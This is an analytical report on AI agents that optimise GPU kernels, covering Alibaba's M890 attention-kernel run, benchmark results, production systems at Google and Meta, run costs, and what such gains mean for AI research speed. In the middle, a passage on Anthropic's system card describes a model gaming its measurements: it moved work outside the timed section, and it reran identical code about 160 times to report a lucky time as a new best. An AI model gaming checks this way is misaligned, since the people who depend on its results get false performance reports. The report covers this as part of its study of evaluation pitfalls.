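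However, KernelBench measures how often a model can beat the baseline across 50 problems, while the M890 task measures how much it can improve one kernel. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 were one problem apart on KernelBench, but GLM 5.1's M890 kernel was about 1.5 times as fast as Kimi K2.6's. Qwen3.6-Plus beat torch.compile on nearly half the KernelBench problems but made almost no progress on the M890. It may have had trouble with the new chip, stopped early or had an unusually poor run.

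The speedups also depend on the baselines. PyTorch on an H100 uses libraries that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years, so doubling its speed can be harder than making an untuned Triton kernel several times as fast on a new chip. Claude Opus 4.6 came out one problem ahead of Qwen3.7-Max, which suggests that at least one American model might have been competitive on the M890.

### Independent results

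Zhang and colleagues published a stricter version of KernelBench in July 2026. They had tested models of the same generation on it in May, without giving them feedback, and the scores were much lower. On Level 3, GPT-5.5 wrote correct kernels for 96% of the problems but beat PyTorch on only 32%, and its correct kernels averaged 0.92 times PyTorch's speed. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat PyTorch on 38%, the highest share, and averaged 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8 beat it on 24% and averaged 0.63.

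Kimi K2.6 is the only model in both comparisons. It beat the baseline on 80% of the Level 3 problems in Alibaba's test and on 24% in the stricter one. Much of this difference probably comes from the model being able to measure a slow kernel and revise it hundreds of times in Alibaba's test.

The stricter test also had hidden inputs and a baseline that used PyTorch's fast mode for matrix multiplication. Alibaba hasn't reported whether it turned that mode on for torch.compile. If it didn't, some kernels in its test may have been faster than torch.compile largely because they used that mode.

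Zhang and colleagues did not test Qwen3.7-Max, so their results can't confirm or refute its 96% score. Running it as an agent against their baseline and hidden inputs, with the same 500 tool calls, would show how much of that score it keeps under stricter testing.

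## Other agents that write kernels, in research and in production

Two months before Alibaba announced the M890 run, researchers at Nvidia reported leaving an agent to work on an attention kernel for seven days. By then, Google and Meta were running agent-written kernels in their data centers. These and other groups report speedups ranging from a few percent to several hundredfold, depending mostly on how good the starting code was.

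### Evolutionary search

In Alibaba's run, one agent seems to have revised one kernel from start to finish. Many research systems use evolutionary search instead. They keep a collection of kernels, called a population, and have a language model write new ones based on several of the old. Du, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Smith*, describe one such system from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the Chinese chipmaker MetaX. It starts with a PyTorch program for one operation and repeats four steps:

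1. The software picks several kernels from its archive, some because they are fast and some because they differ from the fast ones.
2. It puts them in a prompt with the PyTorch program and earlier test results, and the model writes a new kernel.
3. A test server compiles the new kernel, compares its output with PyTorch's and measures its running time.
4. The software adds the kernel to the archive with its score, and passes any error messages on to the next prompt.

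The software organises the archive by each kernel's complexity and score, following a method called MAP-Elites, which groups programs by their features and keeps good ones from every group. A simple, slower kernel can therefore stay in the archive alongside a complicated, fast one.

Keeping a population of kernels can save ideas that come too early. On the M890, having one block process four tokens together made sense only after Split-K. An agent that tried it first and kept only its fastest version would discard the change and have to rediscover it. A population can keep it until another kernel uses Split-K, and a later prompt may then show the model both.

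The search needs accurate timing. After one lucky measurement, it can replace a better kernel with a mediocre one and then build later kernels on the wrong version. Du and colleagues warm up the chip, time each kernel repeatedly, drop outliers and replay recorded launches, which keeps the variation within 1%. Their software also rejects kernels that merely call PyTorch.

The team gave every model 40 rounds on each KernelBench problem. Its own model's kernels averaged 3.70 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch and Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 3.33, counting any kernel slower than PyTorch as zero. On the hardest problems, Claude averaged 2.02 and the team's model 1.02. The team had trained its model on individual steps selected from earlier searches, rewarding it for speeding up the kernel in the prompt. Training on all the steps worked poorly because the later prompts already contained fast kernels,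 which the model memorised.

The same team's test on MetaX chips is closer to Alibaba's. It covered 45 common operations, such as softmax. A language model had written the starting CUDA code for each, and the team had checked that it was correct. Under a similar protocol, DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model, made this code 8.0 times as fast on average. A few very large speedups can raise this arithmetic mean considerably, and about a quarter of DeepSeek's kernels were no faster than the originals. Still, the model came near Alibaba's tenfold figure on another Chinese chip, starting from untuned code.

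### One agent working for days

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, argue that evolutionary search gives the language model too small a part. If Pₜ is the population after t rounds, an evolutionary system produces its next kernel as

xₜ₊₁ = Generate(Sample(Pₜ))

Fixed software does the sampling. The model only generates, with no chance to look something up or test a change before it commits to an answer. The Nvidia team replaced both steps with an agent:

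xₜ₊₁ = Agent(Pₜ, K, f)

Here K is a library of reference material and f is the test of correctness and speed. The agent decides which earlier versions to study, what to read and when to test, and it may make many failed edits before saving a new version. The system keeps a version only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best so far. Apart from the reference material, this process looks much like the M890 run.

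For the seven-day run, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an Nvidia B200 and asked it to speed up attention on long prompts. They supplied programming guides, hardware specifications and the source code of FlashAttention-4, the newest version of the standard attention library, but did not intervene during the run. The agent explored more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions.

They compared the result with FlashAttention-4 and with the attention kernel in cuDNN, Nvidia's closed-source library, each of which experts had spent months on. In causal attention, where each token attends only to earlier ones, the agent's kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. In non-causal attention, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts, and the difference on short ones was within measurement noise.

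The changes behind these gains were much finer than those on the M890. Version 19 checked at each tile whether the partial output needed rescaling, which forced threads to wait for one another. Version 20 dropped the check and always rescaled, multiplying by 1 when no change was needed. That raised non-causal speed by 8.1% and causal speed by 1.6%. In version 33, the agent took 8 registers (the chip's fastest storage) from each group of threads with some to spare and gave them to groups running short, which made non-causal attention 2.1% faster. As on the M890, progress came in jumps, separated by long stretches with little or no improvement.

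Chen and colleagues also ran the tests missing from Alibaba's report. They timed the finished kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, text length and masking, most of which the agent had never tuned for. It beat cuDNN on 68 of them and FlashAttention-4 on 74, with average gains of 10% and 3% respectively. In a separate task, the agent adapted the kernel in about 30 minutes to models in which several queries share keys and values.

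Other experiments show how much the software around the model matters. Nvidia's system includes a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck, for example when it keeps alternating between fast, incorrect kernels and slow, correct ones. After 24 hours of work on a decoding kernel, the full system's version ran in 18.4 microseconds, compared with 34.6 without the supervisor. Alibaba hasn't said whether its harness had anything similar.

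Removing the reference material did much less harm. The decoding kernel took 18.8 microseconds, and a kernel for another operation took 374 microseconds instead of 327. The lack of documentation may therefore have hindered Qwen3.7-Max less than one might expect. But Claude had probably learned a lot about Nvidia's chips in training, and Qwen3.7-Max can't have learned as much in its training about how the M890 performs.

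When the researchers gave their agent the same time as three evolutionary systems, about 11 hours per task, its kernels were around 31% faster than those from the best of those systems. Working on a single line of versions therefore doesn't seem to have been a serious handicap. However, eight agents that exchanged kernels every four hours ended with running times 4% to 13% lower than the best of eight that worked alone.

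The best of the eight separate runs reached 15.5 microseconds on the decoding kernel after 32 hours, 18% faster than the 24-hour run. The extra eight hours probably account for some of the difference, and picking the best of eight runs for the rest. Alibaba's figure may likewise be the best of several sessions.

After half a day, the agent's kernel for one type of attention was faster than the expert-written reference in only 10.5% of the test cases.

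*Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026) shows how a kernel's measured advantage shrinks against a stronger baseline. Its agent, KernelSeek, wrote attention kernels for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips without using Nvidia's kernel libraries. The kernels had to match vLLM's interface so they could directly replace existing ones. The Blackwell kernel beat FlashAttention-4 in 98 of 124 scenarios, but it was the fastest in only 63 when the comparison also included cuDNN. Its average gain over the fastest available kernel in each scenario was 7%, and the Hopper kernel's was 10%.

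Other groups have tried simpler and more elaborate arrangements. *AutoKernel* (2026) first profiles a whole model to find the kernels that take the most time. An agent then edits a single file, and the software keeps the change, reverts it or moves on to another kernel. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) ran eight Claude agents in parallel on FlashAttention-4, each with its own GPU and its own copy of the code. After a restart, the agents read a progress log to resume their work. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) adds a supervising agent that starts and monitors the others. The paper reports the better of two runs for most of its settings.

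### Long runs and kernel tests from model makers

Z.ai also published a long kernel test with GLM 5.1, which came second on the M890 task. According to *GLM-5.1*, a blog post by the model-hosting company Novita AI, Z.ai ran four models on the 50 problems of KernelBench Level 3 for more than 1,000 turns. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* says each problem ran in an isolated container.

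By geometric mean, GLM 5.1's kernels were 3.6 times as fast as the PyTorch originals, and Claude Opus 4.6's were 4.2 times as fast. Code from PyTorch's own compiler was 1.15 times as fast as the originals with normal settings and 1.49 times as fast with the most thorough tuning, so GLM 5.1's kernels were about 2.4 times as fast as the compiler's best. Z.ai ran the test itself, but it reported that a competitor's model came first.

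The test also shows that staying productive over a long session is a fairly recent ability. GLM-5 improved quickly and then levelled off, while its successor, GLM 5.1, kept improving well into the run. According to a talk summarised in Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, older models levelled off on CUDA kernels after around 800 runs, while GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept improving. The speaker also described a 600-run session in which Z.ai's model sped up a database from 6,500 to 21,500 queries a second. Z.ai has since made long tasks the main selling point of GLM-5.2, the next model in the series.

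Anthropic uses kernel speedups to judge how close its models are to automating AI research. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup on its kernel task with 40 hours of human work. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives the model's best result as a 399-fold speedup. The starting code must have been extremely slow, because no well-tuned kernel could become 300 times faster. This speedup therefore can't be compared with Alibaba's, although the conversion into human hours makes it easier to interpret.

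Best results can also be erratic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup on the same task, less than the 252-fold speedup of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 is the stronger model on most work.

The card describes two kinds of misleading measurement. In one, during a test of speeding up language model training, Mythos Preview moved the work into a function outside the timed section, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded trials with such problems, and people checked all the top-scoring trials.

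In another session, the model finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a faster time by chance. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. The difference is 1.4%, which would hardly affect a tenfold speedup but would be a large part of a 3.5% gain over cuDNN. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues averaged ten runs of each measurement.

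### Kernels in service

In production, the overall speedup from a faster kernel depends on the kernel's share of total running time. The best-known early case of an agent improving production kernels is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an evolutionary system built on Gemini models. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, making a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, the baseline was a set of expert-designed rules.

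This shortened Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up roughly 5% of that time. Google DeepMind said the search took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. The system also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster by editing low-level GPU instructions, which engineers normally leave to the compiler.

AlphaEvolve has since been used for other work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes it as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. The update doesn't report a newer kernel speedup from Google's own data centers. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and the general release followed in July 2026.

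Meta's KernelEvolve is the closest production counterpart to the M890 run, because it writes kernels for Meta's own MTIA chips as well as for Nvidia and AMD GPUs. An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and a performance goal. The system then builds a tree in which each node is a kernel and each branch is an attempt to improve it. A new attempt can draw on its parent kernel's history or on related kernels. It can also use neither, which gives the search a fresh start when it stalls.

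Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, explains how the system of that name writes kernels for MTIA, a chip missing from public training data. Meta's engineers put manuals, instruction lists and known good techniques for the chip in a searchable library. When a test shows that a kernel is limited by memory bandwidth, for example, the system retrieves the documents on memory and adds them to the prompt.

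The team's research paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), compares one-dimensional convolution across chips. Meta uses this operation to condense a user's history into a shorter form. PyTorch can run it directly, or engineers can reshape the data to use faster code for two-dimensional convolution. On an Nvidia H100, after a search of 300 steps, KernelEvolve's version was 2.30 times as fast as the direct method and 1.62 times as fast as the reshaping method. On Meta's third-generation MTIA chip, it was 6.54 and 4.71 times as fast. The paper attributes the difference to the less mature libraries on MTIA. Its largest speedup, 17 times, was also on MTIA. Much of the M890's tenfold gain could likewise come from the chip's software being new.

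KernelEvolve's convolution kernel was fast only on the kind of data Meta had tuned it for. On a much larger input, it ran at about half the speed of the PyTorch workaround. Meta therefore checks the shape of the data and uses the standard library when the new kernel would be slower. Anyone running the M890 kernel might need the same precaution for prefix lengths and batch sizes Alibaba didn't test. The paper includes the source code of Meta's convolution kernel, so outsiders can examine it.

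Across whole models, Meta reports over 60% more throughput for an advertising model called Andromeda on Nvidia GPUs, and over 25% more in training another advertising model on MTIA. The same work would therefore take at least 37% and 20% less chip time, respectively. These savings are far larger than Google's 1%, and Meta says the Nvidia baseline already used PyTorch's compiler and vendor libraries. But Meta doesn't say in the post how many kernels changed or how much each contributed. Meta also says there that all of KernelEvolve's kernels on KernelBench were faster than PyTorch's, whereas the paper claims only that they were correct.

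For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than its speed. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one of the operations that prepare a model's input, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate servers. In one deployment, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with separate servers, compared with 61 when the client did the preparation. Engineers need two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel by hand for each platform, so without automation many of these small operations would have no kernel.

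Kernel-Smith's contributions to open-source software are the best-documented examples of how a faster kernel affects a server's speed. For each one, people extracted a piece of code from an existing project, prepared tests with help from a language model, ran the search and submitted the result to the project's maintainers. SGLang's developers merged one such kernel, which prepares data for attention. Tested on its own on an Nvidia H200, it was 4.78 times as fast as the code it replaced. In 24 tests of complete serving, the effect on response time ranged from a 0.35% slowdown to a 1.75% improvement, and most improvements were below 1%.

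The second kernel went into LMDeploy, another program for serving language models. It was only 1.36 times as fast as the original, but it raised the throughput of a full DeepSeek model by 1.85% to 3.00%. This smaller speedup saved more than the first kernel's because the operation took up more of the total time, about 7% to 11%. Attention with a long prefix can take a much larger share than either operation, so a valid tenfold speedup there could raise throughput much more.

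### How unusual the M890 run was

A 35-hour session was long in May 2026, but Nvidia's agent had already worked five times as long on a harder target. A tenfold speedup is also not rare when the starting code is a first version. Besides the results on MetaX and MTIA, Du and colleagues sped up a module from DeepSeek's newly released Engram code 14.59 times on an Nvidia H200.

Gains over expert-tuned kernels are much smaller. For standard attention on Nvidia's newest chips, gains over the best available kernel were mostly below 10%. They can be larger for newer or less common operations. In Nvidia's 24-hour runs on three of these, the agent's kernels were 1.10 to 1.60 times as fast as expert-written references. The M890 result belongs with the speedups over untuned code unless Alibaba shows that SGLang's Triton kernel ran well on the chip.

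More unusually, the model in Alibaba's run had little reference material. The agents at Nvidia and Meta both had hardware documentation, and Nvidia's could also study the best existing attention kernel.

The table runs roughly from untuned starting code to expert-tuned kernels.

| Work | Chip | Baseline | Method and length | Speedup | Code or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram module, Du and colleagues | Nvidia H200 | New research code | Population | 14.6x | Merged into a kernel library |
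| Qwen3.7-Max's attention kernel | Zhenwu M890 | SGLang's Triton kernel | One agent, 35 hours | 10x (mean) | None reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, tested by Du and colleagues | MetaX | CUDA written by a language model | Population, similar to the 40-round test | 8.0x (mean) | Benchmark only |
| Convolution, *KernelEvolve* | MTIA v3 | PyTorch workaround | Tree search | 4.7x | Built for production |
| GLM 5.1, reported by Novita AI | Nvidia H100 | Ordinary PyTorch | One agent, over 1,000 turns | 3.6x (mean) | Benchmark only |
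| Convolution, *KernelEvolve* | Nvidia H100 | PyTorch workaround using cuDNN | Tree search, 300 steps | 1.6x | Source code published |
| LMDeploy kernel, Du and colleagues | Nvidia H200 | Existing serving code | Population | 1.4x | Merged; up to 3% more throughput |
| Matrix multiplication, Google DeepMind | Chips that train Gemini | Experts' rules | Population, days | 1.2x | In use; 1% less training time |
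| Attention, *Ask, Don't Equip* | Nvidia Blackwell | Fastest available kernel | KernelSeek agent | 1.07x (mean) | Built to fit vLLM |
| Attention, Chen and colleagues | Nvidia B200 | cuDNN | One agent, 7 days | Up to 1.035x | Main changes described |

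## What the run implies for AI infrastructure

The new kernel can speed up AI development only if it speeds up a whole server and that server's work matters to research. Most of the kernel's tenfold gain is lost across these two steps.

### From one kernel to a whole server

The earlier estimate for a complete model uses Amdahl's law, so it depends on attention's share of the running time.

| Attention's share of the time | Speedup of the whole with a tenfold faster kernel | Speedup if attention took no time at all |
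|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22x | 1.25x |
| 50% | 1.82x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.57x | 5x |

Yi and colleagues measured attention's share of running time at up to 53% on two small models. The share depends heavily on prompt length and on how many requests the server handles at once, as a rough calculation for Llama 3 8B shows. To produce the next token, the chip reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, but it reads a separate KV cache for each request. The weights take up about 16 GB at two bytes per number, and the cache for a 32,768-token prefix takes up about 4.3 GB across the model's 32 layers. If running time is proportional to the data read, attention takes 21% of it with one request, 52% with four and 81% with sixteen. With 2,048-token prefixes, it takes sixteen requests to reach 21%.

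These figures assume that attention already reads memory at full speed. A kernel ten times slower would take up a larger share of the total time, 73% with one long request, and replacing it with a full-speed kernel would make the whole server 2.9 times as fast. But few companies would serve customers with such a slow kernel if their chip supplier offered a better one. If T-Head's own attention code already runs well on the M890, the new kernel might speed up a real server very little.

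Changes in model design also affect how useful a kernel is. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026), the model uses Gated DeltaNet to reduce the hardware needed for long prompts and QSA to skip data it doesn't need for its answer. Both reduce the work that a conventional attention kernel would do. A kernel that reads the whole prefix would need changes before it could skip parts of it, so the kernel from May may already be out of date for Qwen4-Max.

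### From serving to research

Extend Attention is an operation for running a finished model. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, needs different attention kernels because it has no KV cache and must also compute how to adjust the weights. The new kernel could still help with the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The model attempts each task many times and training rewards the good attempts, so developers spend a lot of chip time generating text. Agents that do research use the same serving software.

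A simple economic model gives an idea of what the saved chip time is worth. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Human or AI labour produces ideas and the code to test them, and compute runs the tests, so each is less useful without the other. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 1.46, while doubling both multiplies it by 2.

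Suppose attention takes 20% of serving time, and a developer uses a quarter of its research compute for serving with this kernel. The new kernel cuts serving time by 18% and total research computing time by 4.5%, which is like having 4.7% more chips. If research speed scales as compute to the power 0.45, research goes about 2% faster. If attention took 80% of serving time, research would go about 9% faster. The quarter is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that every chip previously ran the slow kernel. Similarly, Google made a kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

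Growing compute needs can quickly absorb such a gain. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. At that rate, even a 22% gain across all of a developer's research computing would cover only about three and a half months of growth. Barnett also found that compute limits alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically, which suggests many useful ideas don't depend on having more chips.

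### Why kernels suit agents

An agent working on a kernel can test each idea automatically, get the result within minutes and compare it with earlier results using a single number. A failed attempt uses a little chip time and harms nobody. These conditions allowed Qwen3.7-Max to learn from 432 evaluations in 35 hours.

Much infrastructure work gives slower feedback than kernel optimization. A fault in a training run on thousands of chips may appear only once a week, so an engineer who changes the software has to wait to see whether the fault comes back. At one test a week, 432 tests would take more than eight years. Feedback on a data center's network plan is slower still, since it arrives after the company has bought the equipment.

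Some work also has no single measure of success. A team that schedules jobs on a shared cluster must balance quick answers for some users against cheap processing for others, and guard against failures that may never happen. Someone has to decide which old chips the software should still support, or whether a 5% faster kernel is worth code that nobody else on the team understands. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, similarly notes that real tasks in general depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

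Models far newer than Qwen3.7-Max still have trouble with ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Engineers can extend the method beyond kernels wherever software can score the result. One example is chip design, where software reports a circuit's area and power use. Alibaba Cloud reported in September 2026 that Qwen3.8 had worked for more than 60 hours on a bus module, a part that carries data within a chip, starting from a specification. The model called the design tools more than 10,000 times and reduced the module's area by 42% and its power use by 59.5%. As with the kernel, how impressive these reductions are depends on the quality of the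 first version, which the company didn't describe.

### Running time and task length

Press accounts of the M890 run emphasised that it lasted 35 hours, but a run's duration does not measure how long a task the model can do. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this method and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

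METR first times people with relevant experience on a set of tasks, then has the model try the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The formula doesn't include the time the model itself takes, so a model that finishes a ten-hour task in twenty minutes gets the same credit as one that needs two days.

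According to Lee, METR put GPT-5 (August 2025) at three hours and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at twelve. The second figure is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that METR had few very long tasks and often estimated how long those would take humans instead of measuring it. Models have since become even harder to place on this scale. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

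To place the M890 task on METR's scale, someone would have to give the same materials to several kernel engineers and time them until they reached a tenfold speedup. Meta's estimate that optimising a kernel by hand takes two to eight weeks per platform suggests 80 to 320 working hours. That is well above Opus 4.6's twelve hours, but it doesn't mean that Qwen3.7-Max had a longer time horizon. A time horizon describes success on half of many tasks, and Alibaba reported one result on one task. The task also had no pass mark, so GLM 5.1's 7.3x could count as a success or a failure.

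Kernel work is also easier to sustain than its total length suggests. An engineer may spend weeks on a kernel, but most of that time goes on separate experiments of about an hour each. A test after each experiment catches mistakes, and the agent can return to its last good version. Without such tests, an agent can make a mistake early in a 35-hour run and keep building on it until the end.

Whether time horizons from benchmarks carry over to real work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that they don't. He finds that the length of real tasks models could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks with a clear right answer. The M890 task also had a clear target, so by his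 argument it would be a poor guide to what an agent can do on messier work.

### What the run probably cost

Using the model probably cost a few hundred dollars at most, even if every call had carried the maximum amount of text. A more realistic estimate must also include chip time and fresh input, which costs $2.50 per million tokens according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. The number of tokens per call and the price of chip time are assumptions.

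| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 200,000 tokens for each of 1,158 calls | $58 |
| Output | 2,000 tokens per call | $17 |
| Fresh input | 5,000 tokens per call, mostly results from tools | $14 |
| Chip time | One M890 for 35 hours at $3 an hour | $105 |

The cached input and the output come to about $75, and the total to about $195. Without the discount for cached text, the session would have cost about $610, excluding chip time. Reserving an eight-chip server for the model would have raised the chip cost from $105 to $840.

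The estimate of 2,000 output tokens per call is probably too low. At the model's public speed of 208 tokens a second, generating that much output would take about three of the 35 hours, leaving 32 for tests and other waiting. Qwen3.7-Max also tends to write at length, using about 97 million output tokens on the tests in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with an average of 35 million for other models. Five times as much output would add about $70 to the cost of the run.

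People's time probably cost more than the model and the chips together. A METR study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, values an engineer's time at $150 an hour. At that rate, if one engineer spent a week preparing the task and its test script, that work alone would have cost $6,000. A second kernel would need its own test, although the engineer could reuse parts of the first.

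Even so, the kernel could soon pay for itself. Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these chips at $3 an hour each, and attention takes 20% of their time. A kernel ten times as fast would save 18% of the chips' time, worth $540 an hour, and recover the $6,200 in about half a day. The company could therefore afford many failed sessions for each success, as long as its engineers could tell which kernels were correct and its servers had actually been using the slow version.

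### Software for new chips

New accelerators often reach customers before anyone has written fast software for them. A chip needs good kernels for attention, matrix multiplication and dozens of smaller operations, often in several number formats, and new model designs require more. If a chip needed 50 kernels, and each took an engineer the two to eight weeks that Meta estimates, one person would need roughly two to eight years to write them all. Fifty agents working in parallel, each spending 35 hours on one kernel, could finish within two days if every operation had a test and every session succeeded.

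Kernels also need to be tuned again for each generation of chips. According to China AI Dispatch, T-Head plans to follow the V900 with the J900 in 2028, again about three times as fast as its predecessor. A compatible programming interface lets old kernels run on a new chip, but tile sizes and loading patterns chosen for the old chip may waste much of the new chip's capacity.

Nvidia has less of a problem, because its engineers and thousands of outside programmers have tuned code for its chips over many years. A customer who switches to another supplier gives up much of that work. Cheap kernel-writing agents would make switching easier, which is also T-Head's aim in opening its software stack. Agents can improve Nvidia's kernels too, but there is less room for improvement. Meta's KernelEvolve found a much larger gain for the same operation on Meta's own chip than on Nvidia's H100.

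Better software partly makes up for the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can't buy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes China as short of chips and about six to seven months behind the United States in AI. A Chinese company with a slow kernel may have to get more work out of the chips it has, while an American company can often rent more. If a better kernel raised serving speed by 22%, 10,000 chips would do the work of 12,200.

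Faster kernels can't close the whole gap, because they only bring a chip closer to the limits of its memory and circuits. They also don't increase the number of chips that Chinese factories can make. Agents need a working compiler and reliable measurements to start with, which Qwen3.7-Max had because T-Head's engineers had already built a development kit and a profiler. On a chip with neither, the first months of work would be much less like the M890 task.

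### What Alibaba did next

Alibaba put the M890 into large-scale service two months after the run. 凤凰网科技's *阿里云灵骏真武M890超节点成功适配Qwen3.8* (2026), a Chinese news report of 23 July, describes a system of 64 M890 chips that serves Qwen3.8 on Bailian, Alibaba's model platform. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and at one byte each its weights alone would fill 17 of the chips, so the system's speed depends on communication between chips as well as on each chip's kernels. Alibaba said that optimising the whole chain had improved performance on agents' requests by up to 1.5 times, but did not specify the baseline or the changes.

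At its annual cloud conference in September, Alibaba made a much broader claim about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Alibaba (2026) says in its press release that Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 cycles in over a month of fully automated runs. The work included designing the training process, checking data, running experiments and diagnosing errors. An updated version of the model scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's index, up from 40.

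The automated cycles may account for only part of that rise. IT之家's *阿里 Qwen4 和下代视频模型训练中* (2026), a Chinese news report from the conference, attributes the rise to a combination of self-improvement, post-training and other techniques. It counts 33 "effective" cycles, which may exclude those that failed. Alibaba hasn't published the score after each cycle or how much compute it used. The 33 cycles are unrelated to the 33 training jobs that Qwen3.8-Max ran when it reproduced a research paper, which The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) describes.

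Another result from the conference is closer to the M890 run. Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.8 had adapted SGLang to a new T-Head chip it had never seen, to run a new model, Qwen3.8-Flash. Throughput for one copy of the model rose by 96%. This figure is more useful than a kernel speedup because it measures the whole serving process. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a single part could have produced this gain only if that part had taken at least 49% of the serving time, but Qwen3.8 may well have changed several parts. Alibaba Cloud did not name the chip or describe the starting version, so much of the gain could again be due to starting with poorly adapted software.

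By November, Alibaba was also using its own chips for training. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that chief executive Eddie Wu said on an earnings call that the company was training the next Qwen model on T-Head chips. Wu expects that coordinating Alibaba's chips and models will lower computing costs.

None of these accounts mentions the kernel from May. Alibaba may have used it in the July system, or Qwen3.8 may have started from it in September, but the company has reported neither. The chips' role in training is even weaker evidence that the kernel is in use, because the kernel computes attention over a stored prefix and could help in training only when the model generates text for reinforcement learning. Alibaba did give its models more of this kind of work, moving from one kernel to a serving system and parts of the training process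 within four months.

### Whether the gains compound

A better model could write faster kernels, which would free chips for more experiments that could lead to an even better model. If each round made the next one easier, progress would accelerate. The M890 run covers only the first step of this loop, but Anthropic has now provided evidence about the rest.

METR spent several months examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic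 removed some of the evidence before publication, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in over 90%. If the work Claude led had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. Any further speedup would have to come from faster work on the remaining 74%, from extra work that people would not have done, or from more compute.

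Tadepalli thinks compute explains much of the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, but when researchers become more productive, their company also has good reason to buy more chips so that they can test their ideas without waiting. When Tadepalli counts this growth in research compute separately, AI's share falls below 50%. This makes a faster kernel more valuable, since it works like extra compute. It also means that agents can't accelerate research as much if the supply of chips stops growing.

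Better methods can raise capability without larger training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) summarises figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning requires a great deal of generated text, so such gains depend partly on serving speed, which attention kernels affect.

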